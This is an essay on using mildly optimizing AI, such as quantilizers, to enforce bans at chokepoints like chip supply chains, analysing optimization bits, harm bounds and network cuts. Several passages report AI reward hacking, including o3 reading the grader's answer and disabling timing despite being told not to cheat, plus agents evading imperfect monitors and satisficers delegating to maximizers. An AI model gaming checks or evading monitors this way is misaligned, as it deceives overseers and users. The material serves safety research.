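# Enforcing prohibitions at chokepoints with a weakly optimizing AI

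## The case for a weak enforcer at a chokepoint

Writers on AI safety have long considered using an AI system to enforce bans on dangerous technologies. An *enforcer* is such a system, or an institution that relies on one, whose task is to make people comply with a prohibition. The prohibition might cover training AI models above a certain size or making a certain weapon.

Enforcing a prohibition is a contest with violators who can be rich and patient and may have AI systems of their own. An enforcer able to defeat all of them would have to be better than any of them at finding plans that work, and a system that good at finding them may be too dangerous to build. A weaker enforcer would be safer to run, but determined violators might beat it.

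Some prohibitions may avoid this dilemma. A *chokepoint* is an input or step that every route to the prohibited thing passes through and that few parties control. For example, training one of the largest AI models takes thousands of specialized chips, and very few factories can make the best ones. An inspector at those factories does not have to guess who is planning to train such a model. Inspecting the factories is a *chokepoint task*, which succeeds if the enforcer controls a few known points. Finding and closing every workshop that makes an illegal drug is a *pursuit task*, which succeeds only if the enforcer finds and stops many separate violators. The proposal is to give a mild AI only chokepoint tasks.

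### Why hard optimization is dangerous

Optimization here means searching through possible plans, scoring them and picking one that scores well. *Optimization pressure* is how hard a system searches, measured by how small a share of the possible plans it would accept. A system that accepts any plan in the best tenth applies little pressure, while one that accepts only the best plan in a billion applies a great deal. *Mild optimization*, or weak optimization, means stopping at a plan that is good enough.

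The danger is that a plan can score well without doing what people wanted. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that most measures used in training are stand-ins for the real aim, such as user ratings for helpful conversation or passed tests for working code. Ordinary plans tend to score about as well as they serve the real aim, because people had ordinary plans in mind when they wrote the score. The plan with the very highest score is more likely to be strange, and it may have scored so well by exploiting differences between the score and the aim, which researchers call reward hacking.

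In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do, describes asking OpenAI's model o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The program o3 wrote searched the grading software for the correct answer, which the grader had already computed, and returned it. It also disabled part of the timing, so that it appeared to run almost infinitely fast. Misunderstanding does not explain this, since o3 answered "no" all ten times it was asked whether the plan fitted the user's intention.

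A system can understand a rule and still break it if doing so earns more reward. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses the incentives of an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses reward when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose that breaking the rule adds 10 points, and that the monitor catches one violation in twenty and deducts 100. The expected penalty is 5 points, so the agent gains 5 points on average by breaking the rule. Training on such rewards can favour an agent that treats safety rules as obstacles, when it should treat them as evidence of what the people who wrote them wanted. More training can then make the agent better at evading the monitor. An enforcer is exposed to this problem because it has a mission and rules about how it may pursue it.

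It is less clear how often current models behave this way. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on one broad set of tasks, and in every run on one particular task. Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models do it more often, but reports that their methods have become more sophisticated. In July 2026 OpenAI models carried out cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a repository of AI models, apparently to cheat on tests. However, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A falling rate is reassuring for most uses, but less so for an enforcer with power over a whole industry, where a single bad plan could do great harm.

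Giving the system a modest goal does not solve the problem either, because the system can never be certain that it has achieved the goal. An enforcer whose only goal is that no unlicensed computing centre operates can always raise its confidence from 99.9% to 99.99% by watching more people and seizing more equipment, and a hard optimizer would keep doing so. Mildness therefore has to come from how the system searches for plans and when it stops. One formal design, the quantilizer, picks at random from the top fraction of a trusted set of plans.

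### The singleton and the AI Nanny

The idea of an AI enforcer grew out of a broader question about who could stop a whole civilization from harming itself. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it could control the major features of its domain. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine. A singleton could solve coordination problems, such as arms races, that separate powers may be unable to solve. But if it went wrong, there would be no outside power to overtake it, intervene or take in its emigrants, as other states can when one state goes wrong.

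A singleton need not govern much. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that people would hardly notice from day to day, acting "merely as a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", such as basic security. It might bind itself to upholding a few rules agreed by treaty and leave everything else alone. Bostrom also warns against assuming that every singleton would try to expand its powers, as large bureaucracies tend to. That makes a narrow singleton conceivable, though it gives no method for building one. Even a singleton that does very little would, by definition, keep the ability to defeat any challenger.

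Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, made the idea more specific. The AI Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a large force of robots. It would block technologies that threatened its other goals, help to abolish disease and scarcity, and hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Strong inhibitions would keep it from changing its goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or doing things that a strong majority of humans would oppose. The 2012 journal article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* considers both a temporary and a permanent Nanny to hold off the Singularity, the expected point at which machines far more intelligent than people transform the world.

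Goertzel's case has five premises:

- Nobody can practicably halt the advance of technology.
- Individuals and small groups can do more and more damage with less and less intelligence and fewer resources.
- Humans are losing the ability to monitor all this.
- A Nanny is much easier to build than an AI that would reliably bring about a good Singularity.
- A permanent or very long ban on new technology is undesirable.

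The most direct technical objection was to the fourth premise. According to *Nanny AI*, a wiki entry on the proposal, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that building a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of "Friendly AI", the project of building a powerful AI whose goals stay good for humanity. If they are right, the Nanny can't provide extra time for that work, because the work has to be done before the Nanny can be built safely.

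Goertzel's answers to two other objections show that the plan depends on the Nanny being far more capable than everyone it supervises. One objection is that somebody might build a more intelligent machine. Goertzel replies that the Nanny would notice this in advance, as an intelligent person would when supervising a room full of chimps. The other is that the Nanny might seek power for itself, as the AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that AI systems tend to. Goertzel replies that this argument covers AIs competing with rough equals, and that the Nanny would have none. The Nanny would also choose whichever actions it calculates will *best* achieve its goals. This is hard optimization, so its safety depends on its goals and inhibitions being right.

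A chokepoint enforcer would serve as a guardian without needing to be superior. Whether that is possible depends largely on whether small groups can carry out dangerous projects with ever fewer resources. If such projects still need something large and rare, the enforcer can watch that resource, but if they need nothing scarce, there is no chokepoint and it has to watch everyone.

### Compute, chips and training runs

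For advanced AI, the large and rare thing is computing power, or *compute*. A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with very many adjustable values called weights. In *training*, computers repeatedly run data through the network and adjust the weights to improve its output. One complete training process is called a *training run*. Using the finished model, for instance to answer questions, is called deployment. Each use takes far less compute than training does.

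The usual unit of compute is the *FLOP*, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. *AI chips* are processors that do very many of these in parallel. The H100, made by the American company Nvidia, can do roughly 10¹⁵ (a million billion) per second at its peak, and analysts often convert other chips into "H100-equivalents" by comparing performance. A *cluster* is a group of chips that work together as a single system, usually inside one large data centre. A training run that uses a cluster of 10,000 H100s for 100 days at 40% of peak speed performs about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One H100 would need some 2,700 years to do the same work. Cluster size matters so much to an enforcer because a person with a few chips can do many useful things with AI but cannot carry out such a training run in any reasonable time.

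In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) compare compute with data and algorithms, the other technical inputs to AI. People can easily copy and share data, algorithms and finished models. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can withhold them and an inspector can count them. A large cluster is also hard to hide because it fills a big building and draws a great deal of electricity. A small number of firms dominate the supply chain for chip design, chip fabrication and the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Sastry and colleagues add that some specialized models may be dangerous without needing much compute, and controls on large clusters would miss those.

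### The argument in premises

The case for a weak enforcer can now be set out in four steps:

1. Some prohibitions have a chokepoint.
2. Controlling that chokepoint takes little optimization.
3. People can limit the enforcer's *mandate*, the set of tasks and powers it may use, to controlling the chokepoint.
4. Therefore a mild enforcer can suffice for those prohibitions.

The premises have to be true of the same prohibition. If one ban has a chokepoint that is hard to control, and another would be easy to police but has no chokepoint, neither supports the case for a weak enforcer.

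A control point is a chokepoint only if violators can't get around it. They might find a method that needs less of the controlled input, find a new supplier outside the enforcer's reach, or smuggle enough of the input past the enforcer. Whether smuggling succeeds depends on the *tolerable leakage*, the amount that can escape before the prohibited thing becomes possible. An enforcer that loses 300 chips to smugglers still prevents a forbidden training run that needs 10,000, but if better algorithms cut the requirement to 300, it fails even though it performs as well as before.

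Even a real chokepoint may take a lot of optimization to control. Nearly any competent plan will do for checking a factory's output against its licences. But once violators adapt by setting up shell companies, forging documents or bribing inspectors, the enforcer has to anticipate their next trick, and the chokepoint task becomes a pursuit task. The standard of success also matters, because far fewer plans will catch every chip than will stop nine shipments in ten. A high tolerance for leakage therefore allows the enforcer to be mild.

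The enforcer's mandate might not stay limited, because controlling a chokepoint can require powers that reach well beyond it. If the government that hosts a chip factory refuses inspection, somebody has to persuade or coerce it, and giving the enforcer that authority would make its job much wider. Written limits may also fail to bind the system. On one METR task, o3 reward-hacked in 80% of runs. The rate was still 80% when METR added "Please do not cheat", and it was 95% when METR instead asked o3 to use only methods the task's designer likely intended. With twenty runs for each wording, the differences between these rates mean little, but the instructions plainly did not stop the behaviour. Limiting what the system can physically do looks more promising. An enforcer that can only approve or refuse shipments cannot seize a data centre, however it interprets its orders. Its human owners could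 still connect it to other systems later, and the same worry applies to the "night-watchman" proposal for a powerful AI confined to a few protective duties.

If all three premises hold, a mild enforcer can do the job, but that does not make it safe. *My lab's small AI safety agenda*, an essay that favours AI designs that do not optimize at all, calls such designs necessary but probably not sufficient, since an agent of limited ability can still cause a lot of harm if it is powerful and has bad aims. A veto over the world's supply of AI chips is a great deal of power, even for an enforcer that searches only weakly for plans. Mildness removes the danger of extreme plans, but faulty software or a government that captured the enforcer could still misuse the veto.

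If guarding a chokepoint takes so little optimization, the enforcer might not need to be an AI, since a customs office with good records might manage it. An AI could still be useful for reading millions of shipping records or power readings faster than human staff can, with people deciding what to do about any anomalies it finds. That role is far smaller than the Nanny's and requires much less trust in the machine.

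## How much optimization an enforcement task needs

The case for a weak enforcer depends on the premise that controlling a chokepoint takes little optimization. Checking that premise for a particular task requires measuring how much optimization the task takes and how much danger that amount brings. The quantilizer, a design Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015 as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), provides a way to measure both. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper*, gives the main results.

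### How a quantilizer chooses

Given a fraction q that its overseers choose, a *quantilizer* works in four steps:

1. People supply the *base distribution*, a trusted set of plans with a probability for each. They might weight each plan by how likely a competent official would be to choose it.
2. The agent estimates each plan's expected utility, which is its average score over the different ways events could turn out, and ranks the plans accordingly.
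3. It keeps the best plans that together make up a share q of the probability, and discards the rest.
4. It picks one of the remaining plans at random. Plans that were likelier in the base distribution are still likelier in this draw.

At q = 1, the agent discards nothing and imitates the officials. As q approaches zero, it becomes an ordinary maximizer that picks the best plan in the base distribution. Values in between are easy to implement as long as q is not tiny. With q = 1/8, the agent can draw 800 plans from the base distribution, score them all and pick one of the best 100.

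Taylor proved that, for any measure of harm that is never negative, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of a plan drawn from the base distribution. An agent that picks from the top tenth therefore has at most 10 times the expected harm of the base distribution, and one that picks from the top hundredth has at most 100 times. The bound holds even if nobody knows what the harm is, so it covers damage that the designers forgot to count in the score, which is the kind that reward hacking tends to cause.

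To prove this, suppose the base distribution gives a plan probability B. The quantilizer either discards the plan, which lowers its probability to zero, or keeps it, which raises its probability to at most B/q, because the kept plans had a total probability of q and must now add up to 1. No plan therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Expected harm is the sum of each plan's probability times its harm, and no plan's harm is negative, so expected harm also grows by at most a factor of 1/q. It grows by the full factor only if all the harm lies in the plans the quantilizer keeps.

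No method with the same guarantee scores higher than a quantilizer. If a method made any plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, a harm caused only by that plan would break the limit. Every method with the guarantee must therefore respect the same cap on each plan. A quantilizer scores highest under this cap because it raises the best plans to it and drops the others.

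### From a task to a number of bits

Suppose a share p of the base plans would accomplish an enforcement task, and the agent ranks those plans above all the others. Then q = p is enough, because the agent draws only from plans that work. A larger q would include plans that fail, and a smaller q would raise the limit on harm without making success more likely.

Optimization is easiest to measure in *bits*, where each bit discards the worse half of the remaining plans. Keeping the best share p of plans takes log₂(1/p) bits, and the quantilizer's harm is then at most 1/p times the baseline. Each further bit a task needs doubles that limit.

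Choosing a procedure for checking what leaves a chip factory is a chokepoint task. Suppose one in eight of the procedures that competent officials might propose would keep leakage below the tolerable level. The task then needs 3 bits of optimization, and the agent multiplies the baseline harm by at most 8.

Suppose a pursuit task involves 20 people running illegal workshops in different places. Half of the base plans would stop any given workshop, independently of whether they stop the others. About one plan in a million (1 in 2²⁰) stops all 20, so the task needs 20 bits of optimization, and the limit on harm is about a million times the baseline.

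How much risk these factors allow depends on the baseline. Suppose one base plan in a million ends in disaster. In a typical batch of a million plans, one is disastrous and 125,000 accomplish the chokepoint task. Even if the disastrous plan is among the 125,000, the agent has only an 8 in a million chance of picking it. In the pursuit task, only about one plan in the million succeeds, and it may well be the disastrous one, because cutting off a whole region's electricity, for example, would stop all 20 workshops. The limit on the probability of disaster is then slightly above 1, so it provides no guarantee.

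The pursuit task becomes easier if the prohibition can tolerate a few escapes:

| Task | Base plans that succeed | Bits needed | Harm multiplied by at most | Limit on the chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control the chokepoint | 1 in 8 | 3 | 8 | 0.0008% |
| Stop at least 15 of 20 evaders | 1 in 48 | 5.6 | 48 | 0.005% |
| Stop at least 18 of 20 evaders | 1 in 4,970 | 12.3 | 4,970 | 0.5% |
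| Stop all 20 evaders | 1 in 1,048,576 | 20 | 1,048,576 | No limit |

A task with many evaders can still be easy. If 90% of plans would stop any given evader, about 12% would stop all 20, and the task would need only 3 bits. The pursuit task needs many bits because each evader is hard to stop and stopping one does nothing to stop the next. At a chokepoint, the same plan works against everybody. If half of the plans close the only gate that all 20 evaders must pass through, the task needs one bit. A real gate stops everyone only under certain conditions, such as when nothing can substitute for what passes through it.

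The limit can also be understood as the expected harm if officials tried ordinary plans one after another until one worked. At the chokepoint, they would need about eight attempts, with about eight times the expected harm of a single plan. The quantilizer at its worst does no more damage than that. For the pursuit task, they would need a million attempts.

### Setting the limit in advance

An overseer can also start from the risk of harm that people would accept. If the baseline risk is one in a million and they would accept one in 10,000, the agent may multiply the baseline by 100, which allows about 6.6 bits of optimization. That is enough for the chokepoint task or for stopping 15 of the 20 evaders, but not for stopping 18.

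A budget of this kind is useful because theory gives reasons to limit optimization but little help in deciding where to set the limit. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study agents that maximize a fixed score for outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions, as when an untrained robot falls over and stays on the ground.

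Goldilocks' Law, a theorem by the same authors, is more hopeful. If some of the default policies are better than others, then however little information the designers can supply, there is some score and some level of optimization pressure at which the agent does better than the best uninformed behaviour. The theorem shows that a useful middle level exists, but it doesn't give engineers a way to find that level for the score they have.

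Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate in advance the point at which more optimization turns harmful. Their title refers to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once they optimize for it. Training never produces a model that satisfies its objective exactly, and the objective never captures exactly what its developers intended. Without a mathematical description of those two gaps, developers can't tell which gaps are harmless and which become disastrous under strong optimization. Maier and colleagues conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on its optimization. A quantilizer can have such a limit without anyone locating that point, because the harm budget and the baseline determine the limit.

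An enforcer needs a cap on how much more likely any plan can become. A quantilizer has one, but some other ways of keeping an agent close to normal behaviour do not. Marklund and colleagues restrain their agent with a penalty for moving away from default behaviour, and they note that developers often keep large language models close to their pretrained versions in the same way. The usual measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is an average number of bits. By this measure, a quantilizer with q = 1/8 is 3 bits away from its base distribution. An agent that follows the base distribution 90% of the time, and otherwise picks one particular plan that the base distribution would choose once in a billion, is only about 2.5 bits away. Yet it has made that plan 100 million times as likely, so the low average gives no protection if the plan is disastrous.

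### The baseline and the ranking

The example assumed a baseline risk of one in a million, which somebody would have to establish in practice. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of unsolved problems in the theory of agents, ask where trusted distributions would come from and how anyone would estimate their average error. Records of past enforcement would help, but an overseer would need about three million recorded plans without a disaster to be 95% confident that the risk is below one in a million, and no customs service has kept such a record. If the evidence supports only a baseline of one in a thousand, the limit for the chokepoint task rises to 0.8%, which is hard to accept for a catastrophe.

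MIRI lists a related weakness, which is that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions already tend to be very good or very bad. The officials' plans then carry great hidden harms offset by great hidden benefits, and the quantilizer may multiply the harms without keeping the benefits. Checking crates against licences is unlikely to be such a case, but raiding a foreign data centre might be, so the base distribution for a weak enforcer should leave out plans of that kind. The agent can never choose a plan that has zero probability in the base distribution, however small q is.

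The other assumption was that the ranking puts the working plans on top. Suppose instead that another 1% of the base plans rank highest but only look successful, perhaps because they rely on customs declarations that smugglers forge. An agent with q = 1/8 draws one of these plans 8% of the time, while an agent that takes only the top 1% draws one every time. Weak search is therefore less vulnerable to a flawed ranking. The reason is much the same as in Demski and Garrabrant's example, where a random pick from a large heap of apples is probably safe even if one apple is rotten.

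Smugglers would raise the share of misleading plans above 1%, however. Demski and Garrabrant use the term "adversarial Goodhart" for cases where agents deliberately manipulate a measure that someone else is optimizing. If forgers make a tenth of the base plans look successful when they are not, the agent with q = 1/8 fails 80% of the time. The limit on harm still holds because it does not depend on the ranking being right, but the enforcer becomes much less useful. Forgers have fewer ways to mislead an enforcer that ranks plans by a physical count of chips than one that ranks them by the resulting paperwork.

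### Repeated decisions and adapting opponents

Enforcement is rarely a single decision, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose an enforcer makes five decisions and quantilizes each one separately at q = 1/8. Each decision can make a particular choice up to 8 times more likely, so a particular sequence of five choices can become up to 8⁵, or 32,768, times more likely. That is 15 bits of optimization in total, 3 for each decision. If disastrous sequences have a baseline probability of one in a million, the upper limit on the chance of disaster rises to about 3%.

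If each decision does separate damage, the damages add up, and the total is still at most 8 times the baseline. The larger factor matters when the harm comes from a combination of decisions. Refusing one shipment to a company is ordinary, but refusing five in a row might bankrupt the only supplier of some hospital equipment. An official would very rarely refuse all five by chance, while an agent that pushes each decision toward refusal might.

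The remedy is to choose a whole *policy* at once, meaning a rule for what to do in every situation that might arise. If the enforcer draws one policy from the top eighth of a base distribution over policies and follows it, the factor for the entire course of action is 8, however many decisions it involves.

Quantilizing two decisions together takes less optimization than quantilizing each separately at the same q, because the standard applies only to their total. Suppose each decision has a score spread evenly between 0 and 1. An agent that quantilizes them separately at q = 1/8 needs more than 0.875 on both, which only one pair in 64 achieves. An agent that quantilizes the pair needs a total of at least 1.5, which one pair in eight achieves, so it can follow an excellent first decision with a middling second one. This is often good enough for enforcement, where total leakage matters more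 than a superb result at every inspection.

Ranking complete policies need not take a huge amount of computation. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Kosoy, 2018) gives an algorithm that finds the best policy of this restrained kind in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the problem. The algorithm applies to a standard mathematical model of decisions made in sequence, and it assumes that the harm from each step is independent of the harm from the others. That assumption leaves out harm from combinations like the five refusals. A base distribution over policies is also harder to trust than one over single decisions, because officials leave many records of single decisions but few complete rulebooks.

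Violators can also respond to the chosen policy. Suppose that they learn enough each year to halve the share of policies that work. The task then needs one more bit every year, and after seven years it needs 10 bits, with a factor of 1,024. If the enforcer keeps q at 1/8, it stays as safe as before, but only one in 128 of its draws works. Its overseers must then choose between a failing ban and a smaller q. Demski and Garrabrant describe this setting as a knob that seems to improve performance as it is turned, but also raises the risk, until a failure that may be sudden.

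Frequent replanning undoes the benefit of choosing a whole policy at once. An enforcer that responds to each new trick by drawing a new policy at q = 1/8 has, after five tricks, the same factor of 32,768 as one that quantilized five separate decisions. The original policy should therefore already include responses to foreseeable tricks, and p should be the share of policies that still work after violators have responded. By this measure, the number of bits a chokepoint task needs stays low only if violators have few useful responses.

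### Why a threshold does not make an agent mild

A simpler way to make an agent optimize weakly is to make it a *satisficer*, which accepts the first plan whose expected score passes some threshold. A satisficing enforcer might accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of keeping smuggling below the tolerable level.

A threshold rules out poor plans but not extreme ones. *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of an AI that has to paint one car pink. A modest plan can pass a 95% threshold, but so can one that uses enormous resources to reach a 99.999999% chance of success. Which plan the satisficer takes depends on the order in which it considers them, which the threshold doesn't control.

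A plan to build a maximizer would meet the enforcer's threshold. The enforcer might, for instance, commission a second AI with orders to minimize smuggling whatever the consequences. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argued that a satisficer able to improve itself will tend to become a maximizer, because maximizing is a very good way to clear a threshold. According to *Mild optimization*, satisficing is "reflectively consistent" but not "reflectively stable", because a satisficer can accept a plan to build either another satisficer or a maximizer. Smaller steps can have the same effect, since many calculations inside an agent are as easy to write so that they pick the highest-scoring option as so that they pick any high-scoring one.

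A quantilizer has some protection against this. If one in 10,000 of the officials' plans would delegate the job to a maximizer, a quantilizer with q = 1/8 picks such a plan with probability at most 8 in 10,000. The protection comes entirely from the trusted distribution and the random draw. A satisficer that drew plans at random from the same distribution until one passed its threshold would in effect be a quantilizer, and the same limit would apply to it.

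This protection depends on the base distribution. If officials often commission optimizing software, a base distribution modelled on them will contain many plans to do so. Demski and Garrabrant add that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own way of choosing when it improves itself or builds new agents. The random draw also does not remove every tendency to seek power, since the theorems in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) cover quantilizers too. It is therefore safer to keep plans to build or modify AI systems out of the base distribution than to rely on the agent to choose them rarely.

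### When quantilization beats the alternatives

A quantilizer lies between imitating people and maximizing a score, and sometimes one of those extremes is better. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out when. Carey divides a plan's true value into an explicit reward, which the agent can see, and an implicit reward, which it can't. The only assumption about the hidden part is that human demonstrations lose at most k from it on average. The best method then depends on how large the hidden part can get:

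- If hidden harm has no limit but hidden benefit does, quantilizing gives the best guarantee.
- If hidden benefit has no limit but hidden harm does, either maximizing or plain imitation gives a better one.
- If neither has a limit, only imitation guarantees anything.

A quantilizer seems well suited to enforcing a prohibition. The best possible result is that the forbidden thing does not happen, and a plan's score already accounts for that. So a plan can hardly turn out far better than it looked, though it can turn out far worse.

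Carey's guarantee also shows when a quantilizer is worth using. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores 0, and there are no hidden benefits. Imitation then guarantees an average of p − k, and a quantilizer with q = p guarantees 1 − k/p, which is higher exactly when k is smaller than p. Suppose also that a disaster is a thousand times as bad as success is good and follows from one base plan in a million, so that k is 0.001. In the chokepoint task, p is 1/8, far above k, so quantilizing is well worth it. In the pursuit task, k is about a thousand times p, so imitation has the better guarantee, even though officials carrying on as before will almost never catch all 20 evaders.

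Carey also tested the idea in three simulated games, giving the agents a misleading score in each. In Mountain Car, the agent was supposed to drive to a finishing line but earned reward for being far to the right. In Hopper, a simulated robot was supposed to move forward but earned reward for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the agent earned the normal score, but Carey did not want it to trap the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces and scores indefinitely. In all three games, the maximizing agents exploited the misleading score and did worse than the quantilizers, which Carey built by training neural networks to imitate the highest-scoring human games.

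The results were weaker against plain imitation. A quantilizer that learned from the top 1% of games clearly beat imitation in Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including Video Pinball, the only game where the theory predicted an advantage. Carey points out that the agents had only samples of human play to learn from, and that the trained networks only approximated a true quantilizer. This favours building an enforcer as a literal program that scores a list of written procedures and draws one at random, because a network that has learned to resemble such a program does not come with the same guarantee.

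### What the lost performance costs

Google DeepMind has considered quantilizers and does not expect their benefits to justify the loss in performance. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the company's account of its safety plans, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) discuss satisficers and quantilizers as forms of limited optimization. They find such designs appealing because they could prevent reward hacking even when nobody can detect it during training. But they expect weaker optimization to reduce performance significantly, because it restricts an agent's planning and execution uniformly.

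This is a judgement rather than a measurement. Shah and colleagues report that researchers have not tried most methods of limiting optimization in frontier systems. The exception they name is training that ignores long-term results and rewards each step according to whether an overseer approves of it. The judgement is still plausible for the general-purpose systems they have in mind. People want such a system to find the best proof or the fastest program, and an agent that picks a random plan from the top eighth would disappoint them on almost every task.

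A chokepoint task is different because leakage only has to fall below a tolerable level, so extra performance soon stops being useful. Shah and colleagues are more favourable to bounded autonomy, in which an AI carries out well-scoped tasks with clearly defined resources, and they think this gives up relatively little value. An enforcer that only approves or refuses shipments fits that description well. It also aims to keep things as they are, which suits a quantilizer. *Mild optimization* warns that quantilizers may fall short of good results that are very unlikely under the status quo, but a ban can succeed without such results.

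A quantilizer may still delay lawful shipments or inspect more crates than necessary, because it picks a working plan at random rather than the least disruptive one. People can add such concerns to the definition of success, but the task then needs more bits of optimization. If only a quarter of the working procedures also keep delays under a week, p falls from 1/8 to 1/32, and the task needs 5 bits instead of 3. Each further requirement raises the number of bits in the same way, unless the procedures that work already meet it.

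Opponents who don't limit their AI's optimization are a bigger problem. A smuggler's AI can search without restriction for a way through, while the enforcer must settle for plans that are merely good. The extra search may help little if the smuggler still has to get thousands of chips past a physical count, but it may help a great deal if a cleverly forged document is enough. Governments could estimate the difference before building anything by asking experienced officials to write a few hundred inspection procedures and paying skilled teams to defeat them. If 25 out of 200 hold up, p is about 1/8. If none hold up, the task probably needs at least 6 bits and perhaps far more, and a larger trial would be needed to find out how many.

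## What makes a chokepoint hold

A gate stops every violator only if there is no way around it. An enforcer can check this by mapping the routes to the prohibited thing as a network. Each *node* is a party, such as a factory or a dealer, that handles something violators need, and each link shows who can supply whom. A *cut* is a set of nodes that includes at least one from every route, so an enforcer that controls the whole set blocks every violator. The *minimum cut* is the smallest such set, or the easiest to control if some nodes are harder to control than others. An ideal chokepoint is a minimum cut with one node.

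By a theorem of graph theory, the smallest cut has exactly as many nodes as the largest collection of routes that share no nodes. Some single node therefore blocks every route if and only if no two routes are entirely separate, so finding two separate routes is enough to show that a supposed chokepoint does not block them all.

### Finding the cut

Finding a minimum cut does not take a clever AI, because computers can now solve this kind of problem quickly on very large networks. Royset and Wood (2007), in *Solving the Bi-Objective Maximum-Flow Network-Interdiction Problem*, recount that one of the earliest uses of this mathematics, in the 1950s, was to work out how to stop all rail traffic from the Soviet Union into eastern Europe with the least effort.

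The problem is much harder if the enforcer lacks the resources for a complete cut and wants to stop as much traffic as it can. Royset and Wood report that Wood showed in 1993 that this version is strongly NP-complete, which means roughly that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Suppose smugglers use three border crossings. One carries 60 chips a day and takes three inspection teams to close, while the other two carry 40 each and take two teams each. An enforcer with seven teams can close all three. With four teams, closing the busiest crossing leaves one team idle and lets 80 chips a day through, while closing the two smaller ones lets through only 60. On a real network, the enforcer must also choose among a huge number of possible cuts.

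A mild enforcer can often avoid this difficulty because it doesn't need the best plan. Royset and Wood typically accept plans within 1% or 5% of the best, and an enforcer can accept any plan that brings smuggling below a tolerable level. The computation is also fairly safe, since the program can only choose which crossings to close from a fixed list. A larger risk is that the map is wrong, because violators look for routes it doesn't show.

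### A supply chain with one toolmaker

Suppose that only one company, the toolmaker, can build the machines that make advanced chips. It supplies three factories, which sell chips to 3,000 buyers, and any of the buyers might assemble a forbidden cluster. The enforcer could block every route by controlling all the buyers, the three factories or the toolmaker alone, so the minimum cut is one. The effect of a second toolmaker depends on whom it supplies and whether the enforcer can reach it:

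| Supply chain | Minimum cut | Nodes to control |
|---|---|---|
| One toolmaker | The toolmaker | 1 |
| A second toolmaker supplies the same factories | Both toolmakers | 2 |
| The second toolmaker refuses inspection | The three factories | 3 |
| The second toolmaker also supplies a fourth factory, which refuses inspection and sells to everyone | The buyers | 3,000 |

A new competitor inside the enforcer's reach therefore does little to weaken enforcement. Even if there were ten toolmakers, the enforcer could still block production at the three factories. But a complete supply chain outside its reach turns the chokepoint task into a pursuit task.

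The map also leaves out how long a cutoff takes to work. If the toolmaker stops selling, the factories can keep using the machines they already own, and if the factories stop selling, the buyers still have their chips. Machines that run for ten years without help would let the factories keep making chips for that long after the toolmaker shut down. If the machines need the toolmaker's spare parts every month, production would stop much sooner. The toolmaker is the smallest cut, but an enforcer in a hurry may do better to control the factories.

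### Why the number of routes matters

Real controls sometimes fail. In *Stochastic Network Interdiction*, Cormican, Morton and Wood (1998) study networks in which each attempt to close a link succeeds or fails by chance. Suppose an enforcer makes one attempt to close each route, and each attempt has a 90% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance of closing all *n* routes is 0.9^*n*, which is 73% for three routes and about one in 38,000 for 100. To have a 73% chance of closing all 100, the enforcer would need each attempt to work 99.7% of the time.

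An open route helps violators only if they can find it. A smuggler who has one attempt and chooses a route blindly will fail 90% of the time, whether there are three routes or 100. But smugglers who can tolerate losing a few small shipments can test one route after another, and those who succeed can tell others which route worked. This is one reason to expect prohibitions to be harder to enforce on networks with many routes. Cocaine shipments through Central America kept rising despite long-running American efforts to intercept them, according to *Modeling cocaine traffickers and counterdrug interdiction forces as a complex adaptive system*.

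Checking each route twice helps a great deal. If two independent checks each catch 90% of violations, together they catch 99%, and the chance of closing all three routes rises from 73% to 97%. With 100 routes, it rises from nearly zero to 37%. But the checks have to fail for different reasons. If both inspectors rely on the same licence, one good forgery will get past both.

### Tolerable leakage

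These figures treat a single open route as a failure, which is the right standard for some prohibitions and far too strict for others. Suppose smugglers try to move 50 chips a year along each of 100 routes, and 10 routes are open, so they obtain 500 chips a year. A ban meant to stop anybody from obtaining even one chip has failed. But if the forbidden cluster needs 10,000 chips, the same enforcement is easily good enough for that year, since the smugglers would obtain only 5,000 even with every route open.

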